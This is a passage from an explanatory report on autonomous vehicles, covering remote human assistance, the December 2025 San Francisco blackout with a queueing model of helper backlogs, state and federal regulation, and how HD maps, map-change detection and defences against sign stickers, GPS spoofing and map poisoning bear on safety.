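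The 3D picture can also pass the car's mistakes to the helper. If the object detector misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian will be missing from the picture too. A helper who relies on the picture because it is easier to read than several video feeds may then confirm that the road is clear. Showing the car's plan could have a similar effect, because a helper may look for reasons to approve it instead of assessing the scene independently.

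Rewinding helps if the missing information was visible earlier. In the May crash described above, a Waymo car lost sight of an officer who had told it to stop. A helper who rewound the video might have seen the officer's signal. Rewinding would be less useful when glare has affected the camera for the whole approach.

A second helper who watches the same video adds less protection than the formula above suggests, because the same thing may mislead both helpers. Information from another source is more useful. Koopman mentions school bus tracking software that Waymo could have used to avoid the buses. A helper could also use it to learn that the large vehicle in the glare is a school bus at one of its stops.

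### Wording, routine and time pressure

The Austin prompt combined the questions of whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could apply to either question. A helper who was unsure might also choose "No" if the only other option was "Yes". The NTSB does not say which options the helper's screen showed.

A question about a fact can lead to a bad action even if the helper reasons well. Suppose a blurred image is three times as likely to occur when a bus's signals are active as when they are off. If half the buses helpers are asked about have active signals, the chance that this bus's signals are active is 75%, and the helper should answer "Yes". If only one bus in 20 does, the chance is about 14%, and "No" is the more likely answer. But a 14% chance is far too high for the car to drive on, and a planner that receives only "No" can't take that risk into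 account.

A better question would therefore be "Can the car safely pass this vehicle?", with "can't tell" as an option that keeps the car stopped. The wording matters more if cars also ask about scenes they could handle alone, because helpers may then see many parked buses for each one with active signals and come to expect the harmless answer.

Time pressure could make this worse. Waymo measures its helpers on correctness and handling time, and Motional measures how quickly its helpers connect to a car and resolve a request. Speed matters because a waiting car may be blocking traffic, but a target for handling time could discourage a helper from rewinding the video. Waymo also withdraws a helper's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. This encourages care but may make helpers less willing to report their own errors.

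Aurora's helpers work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's work shorter shifts with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch. None of the letters includes an error rate for helpers or a test of how wording, fatigue or deadlines affect their answers.

The companies seem to have the material for such tests. Waymo trains helpers on recordings of real events, and May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into simulations. A company could show the same recordings to different helpers, vary the question or the time allowed, and compare the errors. The sample should include hard scenes as often as cars actually ask about them, or the test would understate the error rate.

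### What the companies do not disclose

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles get help. Waymo argues that the number of requests is not a useful measure of the ADS's performance, because the ADS resolves most of them before a helper answers. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but Markey also asked what share of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan, and Waymo treated that figure as confidential too.

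Estimating the harm from wrong answers requires knowing how often cars act on a remote helper's answer. Waymo reported more than 400,000 trips a week in February 2026. If one answer in 1,000 were wrong and cars acted on an answer once every ten trips, they would act on about 40 wrong answers a week. At once every 1,000 trips, they would act on one wrong answer every two or three weeks. Many of these errors might be harmless, but the public can't tell which estimate is closer.

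Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. It attributes the drop to better lane changes and obstacle avoidance. This suggests that the software got better at handling these obstacles, but without the total number of requests, it does not show whether the cars need less help overall.

Markey also asked for every crash or near miss in which a helper's input played a part. Only Motional answered directly. It reported none, but this is limited evidence because its cars typically still have a human on board. Zoox pointed to the crash reports it sends to NHTSA, but those reports would not include a case like the one in Austin, where a wrong answer led to a violation but not a crash. The public learned of the Austin case because the bus had cameras and the NTSB investigated.

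### What regulators require

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, according to Markey's office. AVSC's best practice is voluntary. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and confirmed that it followed the best practice. The audit covered training, daily operations, and whether the work counted as remote assistance rather than remote driving. The Austin error happened after the audit, so following the best practice did not prevent it.

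Zoox is a partial exception. NHTSA has exempted its cars from some vehicle rules, and the exemption expressly permits remote assistance and sets training and reporting requirements.

The NTSB can recommend changes after its investigation but can't require them. Koopman notes that NHTSA has not responded satisfactorily to many of the NTSB's earlier recommendations on automated vehicles.

California went further on 28 April 2026, when its DMV adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* reports that they include licensing, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the rules as a comprehensive update, and the California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026) calls them the most significant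 changes since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018. Some provisions took effect immediately, and the state is phasing in others.

FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* explains that the rules set different standards for the two jobs. This distinction is reasonable, but the Austin case shows that a remote assistant's one-word answer can determine whether a car breaks the law.

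Companies must also provide a two-way link through which emergency workers, such as police and firefighters, can get a response within 30 seconds. This time limit does not apply to a car waiting for a remote helper's answer.

The reporting duties may expose some helper errors. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* lists system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and collisions among the events companies must report. A wrong answer that leaves a car blocking a street could therefore appear in the data, but one that sends a car past a school bus without incident might not.

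According to Inside Global Tech, a police officer who observes an alleged traffic violation has been able since 1 July 2026 to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must respond within 72 hours. The DMV can also demand information about violations and risky behaviour, and could use that power to ask whether a helper had advised the car and what the helper saw.

Another California law, SB 1246, will require stronger operator support from 2028. International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that the law also allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. These penalties give companies a reason to clear long blockages quickly, but they do not penalise remote helpers' wrong answers if those answers are fast.

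## When many vehicles ask at once

If the cars in a fleet are unsure at different times, each one can ask for help whenever it is slightly unsure. Suppose 800 cars each need a helper 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons. About eight will need one at any moment, and the chance that more than 20 will is about 1 in 10,000. But the cars run the same software, so a single event such as a power cut can make hundreds of them unsure at once. A threshold for asking that works well for each car can then produce more requests than the helpers can handle.

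### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, an outage that began at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which oversees driverless taxi services, give the most detailed accounts. One is from Waymo (2026), and the other is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which the agency filed on behalf of itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

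According to Waymo, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The times below come from the two filings.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
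| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:14 pm | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a helper to confirm that they can go and wait for the answer. Waymo reports no notable trouble in the first hours and doesn't explain why the requests surged at about 5 pm. The sun set around then, so darkness may have made the junctions harder for the cars to interpret.

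The CPUC counts a stop when a car stays still for at least 120 seconds and "cannot proceed" without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 such stops in the area, and in more than 96% of them the car drove on by itself. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars. Waymo cautions that not all of the stops happened at dark signals, because the total also includes stops due to congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour and routine delays such as a crowded merge. Without the figure for an ordinary Saturday, we cannot tell how many stops the outage caused. KQED and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both describe more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that is the number of stops, and some cars must have stopped more than once.

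City records list 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The surge also overwhelmed Waymo's telephone line for emergency workers. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent most of those calls on hold, and the longest hold lasted 53 minutes. Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, later admitted that "we did not perform well in that regard", as KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports.

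At a CPUC conference in January, a Waymo representative said that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). Fire department records list three, but SFMTA expects its records to be incomplete because city staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork.

Waymo blames a backlog of requests. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called it an "operational management failure". The outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so bad connections may have made things worse. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that losing all wireless contact would have left the cars without any help. Waymo describes late answers, not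 lost connections, so a complete loss of contact seems unlikely.

### A queue with assumed figures

A simple model shows how such a backlog forms. It uses 70 helpers, about the number Waymo had on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026. It assumes that there are 800 cars, that each answer takes 30 seconds, and that each car drives for 120 seconds after an answer before it asks again.

The helpers can give 70/30 = 2.33 answers a second. If nobody had to wait, each car would ask every 150 seconds, and the 800 cars would send 5.33 requests a second. The queue therefore grows until the waiting itself slows the requests to 2.33 a second:

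time from one request to the next = 800 / 2.33 = 343 seconds

average wait = 343 − 120 − 30 = 193 seconds

At any moment, about 280 cars are driving, 70 are getting an answer and 450 are standing in the queue. For N cars, the average wait is N/2.33 − 150 seconds, which passes zero at N = 350:

| Cars affected | Average wait (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 300 | Close to 0 |
| 400 | 21 |
| 600 | 107 |
| 800 | 193 |
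| 1,600 | 536 |

This is hard to foresee on an ordinary day. If each of Waymo's 3,000 cars asked once an hour, the helpers would get 0.83 requests a second, and about 25 of the 70 would be busy at any moment. If the requests were independent, the chance that all 70 were busy would be less than one in a billion. From those figures, a manager might reasonably conclude that the company employed too many helpers.

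A rule designed for one car goes wrong here because it ignores the delay that each question causes for other cars. In the model, once the queue has formed, each extra question delays every car by 1/2.33 = 0.43 seconds, a total of almost six minutes across 800 cars.

The model does not reconstruct the December events. In the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension, it would produce about 7,700 answers, nearly all after a stop of more than two minutes. Waymo recorded 1,593 such stops, from all causes, in eleven hours. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and asked for confirmation only occasionally, according to the company's statement in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). The real cars must therefore have asked less often than the model assumes, or far fewer than 800 were near dark signals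 at the same time. A backlog could still have formed if answers took much longer than 30 seconds or if only some of the helpers were free.

The model also leaves out the rest of the fleet. If the other 2,200 cars each kept asking for help once an hour and helpers answered in order of arrival, the average wait would rise to about five minutes, including for a car in Phoenix with a simple question. The model does not account for traffic either. A stopped car can trap others behind it and lead to new, harder questions, but the trapped cars also reach fewer dark junctions.

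### Staffing for bursts

Hiring more helpers works better when requests increase steadily than when they arrive together. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied remote help in which software simulates many possible futures for one car and sends each to a different helper, so a single request creates a batch of tasks. They calculated how many helpers would keep the chance of all being busy at 0.1%, with tasks that take a minute on average.

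As requests become more frequent, the number of helpers needed grows less than proportionally. Drivers in Los Angeles cover more than twice as many miles as those in Minneapolis, but in the model Los Angeles needs only 1.8 times as many helpers, because random peaks partly cancel out in a larger pool. When requests arrive in batches, however, doubling the batch size exactly doubles the number of helpers needed.

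An approximation based on the paper's formulas shows the difference. For λ batches a minute, each with n tasks, and helpers who each finish μ tasks a minute:

staff ≈ nλ/μ + 3.09 · √( n(n + 1)λ / (2μ) )

With 60 single tasks a minute and μ = 1, this gives 84 helpers. If the same 60 tasks arrive in three batches of 20, it gives 138. The second figure is rough because the approximation is less reliable when batches are rare, but a company that planned only for the average number of tasks would employ far too few people.

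Daw and colleagues suggest that rapid bursts of requests may behave like batches. If so, a power cut would act as a batch whose size grows with the number of cars in the city. Their staffing figures don't transfer directly, because a power cut keeps producing questions for hours. But in the simple queue, too, the number of helpers needed grows in proportion to the number of cars. If no car had to wait, 800 cars would keep 160 helpers busy, and 1,600 cars would keep 320 busy. A growing fleet therefore gets no economy of scale in staffing for events that affect all its cars.

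Keeping that many people on duty for a rare event is expensive. Cyprus Mail reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said the company could add helpers to match demand, but Cooper could not say how many people it had added for surges. Public agencies may do some of the work. *Concepts of Operations for Autonomous Vehicle Dispatch Operations* (2020) examined how tasks from automated vehicles would probably change staffing at a regional public safety dispatch centre.

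### Asking less about a known condition

Having cars ask for help less often can achieve more than hiring helpers. If each car in the 800-car model asked after every 480 seconds of driving instead of every 120, the same 70 helpers could support about 1,190 cars before a lasting queue formed. After the blackout, Waymo took this approach with a software update that lets its cars cross junctions with dark traffic lights "more decisively", according to Smart Cities Dive.

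The cost rule for asking supports such a change during a surge. In the earlier example, helpers were wrong 0.1% of the time, and the cutoff for asking was a 0.11% chance of error. If the wait and the delay to other cars make asking 30 times as costly, the cutoff rises to 0.4%. A car with a 0.2% chance of error should therefore ask on an ordinary day but drive on during the surge.

That saves time but adds errors. Over 7,000 crossings, a 0.2% error rate means about 14 mistakes, compared with seven if helpers answered every time. The 0.2% estimate may also be wrong in the same way for every car. A dark junction where an officer is directing traffic is a particular concern, because a car that confidently applies the four-way-stop rule could ignore the officer.

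### Telling the cars about the blackout

Once a few helpers have confirmed that the traffic lights in a district are out, other cars have little need to ask about them. Waymo says it can now mark a region that has a blackout, which gives its cars more context and reduces how often they ask about dark signals. The mark has to be removed when the power returns.

One wrong mark affects every car in the region. Some signals inside a blackout may still work, and others may come back on before anyone removes the mark. A car that expects a dark signal could mistake a red light washed out by glare for a dark one, and would be less likely to ask about it. Cars should use the mark only to interpret a signal that looks dark, and never to treat a signal that appears lit as dark.

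A blackout mark also doesn't help with other problems that affect many vehicles at once, such as the flooded San Francisco streets mentioned earlier. It isn't clear, though, whether the cars there overloaded the helpers.

### Noticing the surge early

Waymo has also added internal alerts for sudden increases in questions about dark signals. These alerts need their own threshold. If vehicles in a city normally send ten such questions every five minutes, an alert set at 25 would go off by chance about five times a year, assuming the questions are independent. A lower threshold would give earlier warning but might lead the company to suspend service unnecessarily.

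An alert helps only if someone acts on it quickly. In December, Waymo knew of dark signals five hours before the surge, then took almost another hour to suspend service. Removing 450 of the 800 cars in the model would end the queue, but those cars need somewhere to go. City reports peaked after the suspension. Cars that stay in traffic can also run out of power, as some Waymo cars did in holiday gridlock in July 2026 (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*).

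### Deciding who gets an answer first

A car blocking an ambulance should get help before one parked at the kerb. Smith suggests that poor systems for ranking and assigning requests can cause delays that keep growing beyond what a shortage of helpers would explain. Pictures from the blackout show some robotaxis blocking others, so helpers might need to free the cars in a particular order, which is hard if the software treats each request separately. Waymo told the March hearing that it was creating a triage system for operational problems.

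Giving some cars priority makes the others wait longer. If 80 of the 800 cars in the model always went first, they would get answers almost at once, but the average wait for the other 720 would rise from 193 to 250 seconds. The ranking also depends on information the car may lack. A car that hasn't recognised the ambulance behind it can't report that it is blocking an ambulance, so emergency workers need a separate way to move the car's request to the front.

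San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that expand as the fleet grows, and joint exercises to test them. An exercise could reveal problems that a queue model leaves out, such as the phone line and the helpers failing at the same time.

### Provoking requests on purpose

Someone could also try to cause a surge with a sticker that makes cars stop and ask for help. This can block a street, but one site is unlikely to overload a large pool of helpers. If 200 cars an hour passed a deceptive sign and each needed a 30-second answer, they would occupy fewer than two helpers on average.

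An attack on something many cars depend on, such as traffic signals or the cellular network, would be more serious. The December outage, which involved a substation fire, is evidence of what such a failure can do, but not of any attempt to cause one. The experiments on deceptive signs and false laser echoes described earlier are only indirect evidence, because they measured errors in perception and driving, not delays among remote helpers.

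Attackers could also exploit the remedies. Setting off a surge alert might get a whole service suspended, and getting a region falsely marked as blacked out would make the cars there less likely to ask for help. Companies can require confirmation from the power utility or from cars in several places before they act, although this takes time. May Mobility's letter to Markey, published together with Interiano's, describes certificate checks on connections to its vehicles. These checks make it harder for an outsider to impersonate a car or a helper, but they don't block requests from a real car that has been fooled by a sign.

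## Correcting perception with maps

A car can resolve some uncertain perceptions by checking its stored map instead of asking a remote human. Each car carries its own copy, so many cars can do this at once without waiting for a person to be free. Glare and parked lorries don't affect the map, but the map can be out of date.

### What a driving map stores

Maps made for automated driving are called high-definition (HD) maps. According to *Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021), Waymo's public dataset includes lane boundaries and their marking types, crosswalks, speed bumps, speed limits, and the position of each stop sign and the lanes it governs. Listing the lanes is useful because a camera image may show a stop sign at a fork but not which branch it applies to.

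These maps store each item as points and lines, which takes little space. The compressed map of road markings in *RoadMap* (2021) averages 36 kilobytes per kilometre, so 5,000 kilometres of streets would take about 180 megabytes. Some maps add a dense layer of three-dimensional points. According to *SceneEdited* (2025), researchers have done much less work on updating this layer than on updating lanes and signs.

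### Finding the car's place on the map

Satellite positioning is accurate to within a few metres, which is enough to load the right section of map but not to tell which lane the car is in. The car then compares the markings it sees with the stored ones. Du, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RTMap*, look for the position and heading T that best lines up the two sets of points. In simplified form, they minimise:

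Σ ‖ T·a_i − b_i ‖² / σ_i²

Here a_i is a point the car detects, b_i is the matching point on the map, and σ_i is their combined uncertainty, so blurred or distant markings get less weight. If the car detects a lane line 1.9 metres to its left, but the satellite position implies 1.5 metres, the match moves the car's estimated position 0.4 metres to the right.

In a test on real drives, the average position error was 12.5 centimetres sideways but 63 centimetres along the road, and a tenth of the errors along the road exceeded 1.5 metres. Lane lines look the same all along a straight street, so they probably fix the car's sideways position much better than its position along the road. An error of 1.5 metres hardly matters for deciding which junction a stop sign belongs to, but it is too large for stopping at a painted line the car can't see.

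Outdated map items make the match worse. When Du and colleagues let the software match against items that no longer existed, the average sideways error rose to 16.3 centimetres.

### Combining the map with what the sensors report

Suppose the map gives a probability π that a stop sign stands at a junction. The detector misses a share m of real signs and reports a sign at a share f of places without one. If it reports nothing, the probability that a sign is there is:

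πm / ( πm + (1 − π)(1 − f) )

With π = 98%, m = 5% and f = 1%, this is 0.049 / (0.049 + 0.0198) = 71%. The table also shows results for weaker priors and for cases where the detector does report a sign.

| Map prior | After no detection | After a detection |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 71% | 99.98% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 8.7% |

The first row shows how a map can help when a sign has been altered. If stickers make the classifier read a stop sign as "speed limit", the stop sign counts as missed, but there is still a 71% chance that it exists, which is ample reason to stop. The last row applies where the map shows no sign. If the detector reports a stop sign there because of a picture on a billboard, the chance that the sign is real is only 8.7%.

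The miss rate m has to fit the current view. If a lorry blocks the place where the sign should be, the detector will miss it every time, so m is 100% and the probability stays at 98%. When a sticker or an overhanging branch causes the same miss in every frame, three frames should count as little more than one. If the software treated each frame as independent evidence, a second miss would cut the probability from 71% to 11%, and a third to 0.6%. With the detector running at ten frames a second, its output would override the map almost at once.

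### When the sign has gone

If the city has removed the sign, the calculation still gives a 71% probability that it is there, and the car stops unnecessarily. Lidar can help because stickers that change a sign's label leave its post standing. Suppose lidar finds a post at 98% of real signs and at 10% of places where a sign has been removed. Finding a post then raises the probability from 71% to 96%, while finding none lowers it to about 5%.

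A new sign missing from the map is more dangerous. With a prior of 0.1%, software could dismiss a correct detection as a probable error and drive through the junction. Lambert and Hays warn that using maps as "hard priors" can lead to confident but wrong assumptions. The prior should therefore depend on how often roads change and how recently someone checked the map.

Lambert and Hays measured how often lanes and crosswalks changed on city streets, using squares 30 metres wide. Over five months, 6.8 of every 1,000 squares changed in Pittsburgh and 0.7 in Palo Alto. If stop signs changed at the Pittsburgh rate, a correct map entry would still have a 99.3% chance of being right after five months and a 99.995% chance after one day.

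The chance that a car entered a changed square was about 1 in 18,000, or roughly one changed square every 540 kilometres. At that rate, 1,000 cars that each drove 200 kilometres a day would meet about 370 changed squares a day.

### Detecting that the map is out of date

*Diff-Net* (2021) describes the conventional way to find a change. The software detects objects in the camera image, matches them with items on the map, and lists anything unmatched in either, so a false detection is reported as a change. *Diff-Net* instead draws the map items into the camera's view and trains a network to compare them directly with the image.

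Lambert and Hays's *Trust, but Verify* (TbV) was the first public dataset with real changes to city maps. It contains 1,043 recordings from six North American cities, averaging 54 seconds, and more than 200 of them include a real change. Three separate panels of reviewers identified, confirmed and described the changes.

Real changes are too rare to train on, so Lambert and Hays saved them for testing. For training, they took accurate maps and altered them in six ways, such as deleting a crosswalk or adding a bike lane. Their best design works in four steps:

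1. Draw the map as it should look from the front camera.
2. Use lidar to remove items that another object hides.
3. Stack the drawing with the camera image and a map of pixel labels.
4. Have a network classify the result as "changed" or "unchanged".

The main model's mean accuracy was 84.2% on artificial changes but 72.3% on real ones, where it correctly identified 67% of changed frames and 78% of unchanged ones. Another design, which processed the map and the image separately before combining them, scored 81% on artificial changes but 49.6% on real ones, no better than chance.

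Lambert and Hays say a large gap remains before such a model could be used on a car. This is because changes are so rare that almost every alarm would be false. If only 1 in 18,000 places has changed and the model wrongly flags 22% of the others, about one alarm in 6,000 is correct.

### Newer change detectors

Later methods try to identify which item has changed. Wild, Ericson and colleagues (2024), in *ExelMap*, tested this on 66 real crosswalk changes in the TbV recordings. Depending on the threshold, the model detected new crosswalks in 68% to 87% of the frames that contained them, but removed ones in only 11% or 12%. Wild and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, which had about nine new crosswalks for each removed one. New crosswalks are easy to simulate by deleting real ones from the map, but simulating a removed one requires drawing a fictitious crosswalk into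 the map by hand. Missed removals are a problem because items left in the map after they are gone make a car react to something that isn't there.

RTMap scored 57.4% on crosswalk changes, against 54.1% for the original TbV method on the same test. Both are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Other methods skip the separate change detector and give the old map to a network that draws a new one. *Mind the map!* (2023) reports an average precision of 93.1% when the old map was accurate, and adding a change detector didn't improve it. In *ExelMap*, Wild and colleagues object that scores like this are hard to interpret because the old map may already contain most of the correct answer. A network that copied the old map would score well as long as nothing had changed.

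*Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior Informed HD Map* (2024) used several years of driving data and found that networks trained on artificial map errors did substantially worse on real changes than on artificial ones. In *ArgoTweak*, Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025) attribute part of the problem to a lack of public data that combines an old map, a current map and sensor recordings. Training on the realistic old maps in *ArgoTweak* significantly narrowed the gap.

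Maps help on roads that haven't changed. In *Leveraging Vision-Based Point Cloud Map Priors for Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (2026), a car's average precision in drawing lanes and crosswalks rose from 0.669 to 0.750 when it also used a map built from other drives, in places that the stored map covered well.

### From one car to the fleet

One car's observation can reach other cars through a shared map. In RTMap, each car uploads the items it saw, with an uncertainty for each point. A server matches observations of the same item, merges them, and sends out the new map. Merging gives more weight to more precise observations. If the map puts a lane line at 10.0 metres with a typical error of 0.3 metres, and a car measures 10.6 metres with a typical error of 0.6 metres, the merged position is 10.12 metres.

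Averaging can correct measurement errors, but if a line has been repainted 1.5 metres away, averaging puts it where no line has ever been. The software therefore has to recognise the change first. *RoadMap* shows new lines gradually replacing old ones as more cars pass.

Du and colleagues found that merging improved the map quickly. On straight roads, average precision was 45.6% on the second pass and 57.6% on the third, compared with 39.9% for the best method that used only the current drive. The test had only 15 short clips, six of them on straight roads.

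Waiting for several cars to report a change also reduces false alarms. With the TbV model's error rates, an alarm is about three times as likely at a changed place as at an unchanged one. Starting from odds of 1 in 18,000, it would take 11 independent alarms in a row to make a change 90% likely. Cars with the same software can all mistake the same shadow for a change, so even 11 alarms may not be enough. *ExelMap* notes that developers assume the map would steadily get worse unless humans checked the changes. *CleanMAP* (2025) describes a partly automatic alternative that merges only high-confidence observations.

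Large companies can update maps quickly. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *PGU-Decoder* that the Chinese map company Amap moved from weekly to hourly updates across more than 360 cities and cut the cost of manual checking by 95%. These are the company's own figures. The system starts from road shapes that other software has already produced, so an hourly update doesn't mean a change on the street reaches every car within an hour.

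Temporary closures are harder still, because a road crew can close a lane for 20 minutes and leave before any map update arrives. Lambert and Hays say such closures are far more common in cities than permanent changes, but they excluded them and would leave them to the car's own object detection. A map that shows the lane as open can even do harm if the planner uses it to discount a few uncertain cone detections.

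### Choosing between the map and the sensors

When the map and sensors disagree about a stop sign, acting on the more cautious reading usually works better than always trusting one of them. A car that always trusted the map would run new stop signs, and one that always trusted its sensors would run hidden ones. If running a stop sign is 99 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the rule given earlier for doubtful detections sets the cutoff for stopping at a 1% probability that the sign is real. The car would then stop at 71% and drive on at 0.3%. It would also stop for the billboard at 8.7%, so it still needs to check a sign's surroundings as well as the map.

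The cautious choice is also clear when the map and camera disagree about a speed limit, because the car can obey the lower one. It is less clear when they disagree about a lane. Suppose the map places a lane between 0 and 3.5 metres from the kerb, and the camera places it between 1 and 4.5 metres. The two positions overlap by 2.5 metres, so a car 2 metres wide can stay within both while it slows down. If the positions differ by 2 metres instead, the overlap is only 1.5 metres and the car doesn't fit. Following the map might then take it into a barrier, and following the camera might take it into oncoming traffic.

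That is a good time for the car to stop and ask a human, who can look for old paint, cones or the path other drivers are taking. The answer can also help other cars if the company adds it to the shared map with an expiry time, much as Waymo marks regions with a blackout.

### The utility pole in Phoenix

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software and map on all 672 of its driverless cars, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that together could lead to such a collision:

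- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- No other object nearby would have made the car steer away.

The map was therefore one factor. The damage score suggests that the car had detected the pole but underestimated the harm of hitting it, though the filing doesn't define that term. A Waymo spokesperson told The Robot Report that the company had filed the recall over "a mapping and software issue".

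The missing edge looks like an omission, since Waymo's remedy was to make the map meet its own specifications near poles and nothing in the filing suggests that the alley had changed since the survey. A detector trained to find changed lanes and crosswalks would probably not have detected it. The planner seems to have treated the area as drivable because the edge was missing, which is a risky default for any map.

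Waymo finished updating the software on 3 June, and all the cars had the new map by 6 June, 16 days after the crash. Either correction alone would have removed one of the four conditions, but making both protects the car if a future map omits another edge or the software misjudges another pole.

### Driving with little or no detailed map

The main argument against detailed maps is the cost of making and maintaining them. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes people marking road shapes to the centimetre and then checking the result. On a campus under construction, its researchers could not get an accurate map of some roads. A car that draws its own map as it drives could use such roads and enter a new city without waiting for a survey.

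The maps that cars draw for themselves are still much poorer than stored maps. Wild and colleagues write in *ExelMap* that these maps cover only about 100 by 50 metres around the car and often contain false items. If the car is in the middle, the map extends 50 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in 3.6 seconds at 50 km/h. Wild and colleagues also cite evidence that flaws in the standard tests had inflated published results, in some cases by more than 45 percentage points. Du and colleagues expect cars without a stored map to manage basic functions such as keeping to a lane and emergency braking, but consider shared maps necessary for Level 4 driving in dense cities. They work for a company that builds such maps, so their view is not neutral.

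A car without a map also lacks an independent check on its cameras. Suppose 30% of the junctions it approaches have a stop sign. If its detector reports nothing, the chance of a sign falls to 2%, compared with 71% for the car with the map. A sticker that hides the sign from the detector would be much more likely to fool the car without the map.

*Uni-PrevPredMap* (2025) trains one network under three conditions: with no earlier information, with its own recent predictions, and with those predictions plus an imperfect stored map. The network learns to use a map when one is available without depending on it. A developer could pair such a network with a sparse map of stop signs, speed limits and the lanes they apply to, which would be cheaper to maintain than a complete map.

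### False positions and corrupted maps

A correct map can still mislead a car that has the wrong position. An attacker who transmits false satellite signals could make the car load the wrong section of the map or calculate its position as one lane to the side. A one-lane error may be hard to detect because parallel lane lines match almost as well when the whole map shifts by one lane. A shift along a straight road may also be hard to detect, and could make the car expect a stop sign 20 metres too late. The laser attack on localisation mentioned earlier targets the car's other way of finding its position, which is to match its surroundings to the map.

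The car can check each satellite position against its wheel and motion sensors. If those sensors predict its position to within 0.5 metres and the satellite reading has a typical error of 3 metres, a sudden 10-metre jump scores 100/9.25 = 10.8 in the comparison used earlier for cameras and radar, above the limit of 9. A false signal that drifts by 10 centimetres a second is harder to catch, because the car may adjust its own position estimate to match each small step. Comparing positions over a longer period would help, and so would checking against landmarks that fix the car's position along the road, such as crosswalks. RTMap's tests added random position errors of a metre or two, so they show little about how it would handle a deliberate drift.

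Corrupted map data can affect every car at once. If someone deleted a stop sign from the shared map, the prior probability of a sign at that location might fall from 98% to 0.1%, and a single missed detection would then leave a car with almost no reason to stop. Digital signatures can show that nobody has altered the map since the company released it, but they don't reveal errors that were already in it.

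Shared map updates give attackers another route, which requires no access to the company's computers. If stickers on a stop sign make every passing car miss it, all the cars will report that it has gone. The server may then remove the sign from the map, so the map can no longer correct the cars' mistake. Eleven matching reports would be no protection, because they would all have the same cause. Developers could reduce this risk by requiring a human to approve the removal of any stop sign, while adding new signs to the map with less evidence. Under that rule, cars would sometimes stop needlessly where a sign really had gone.
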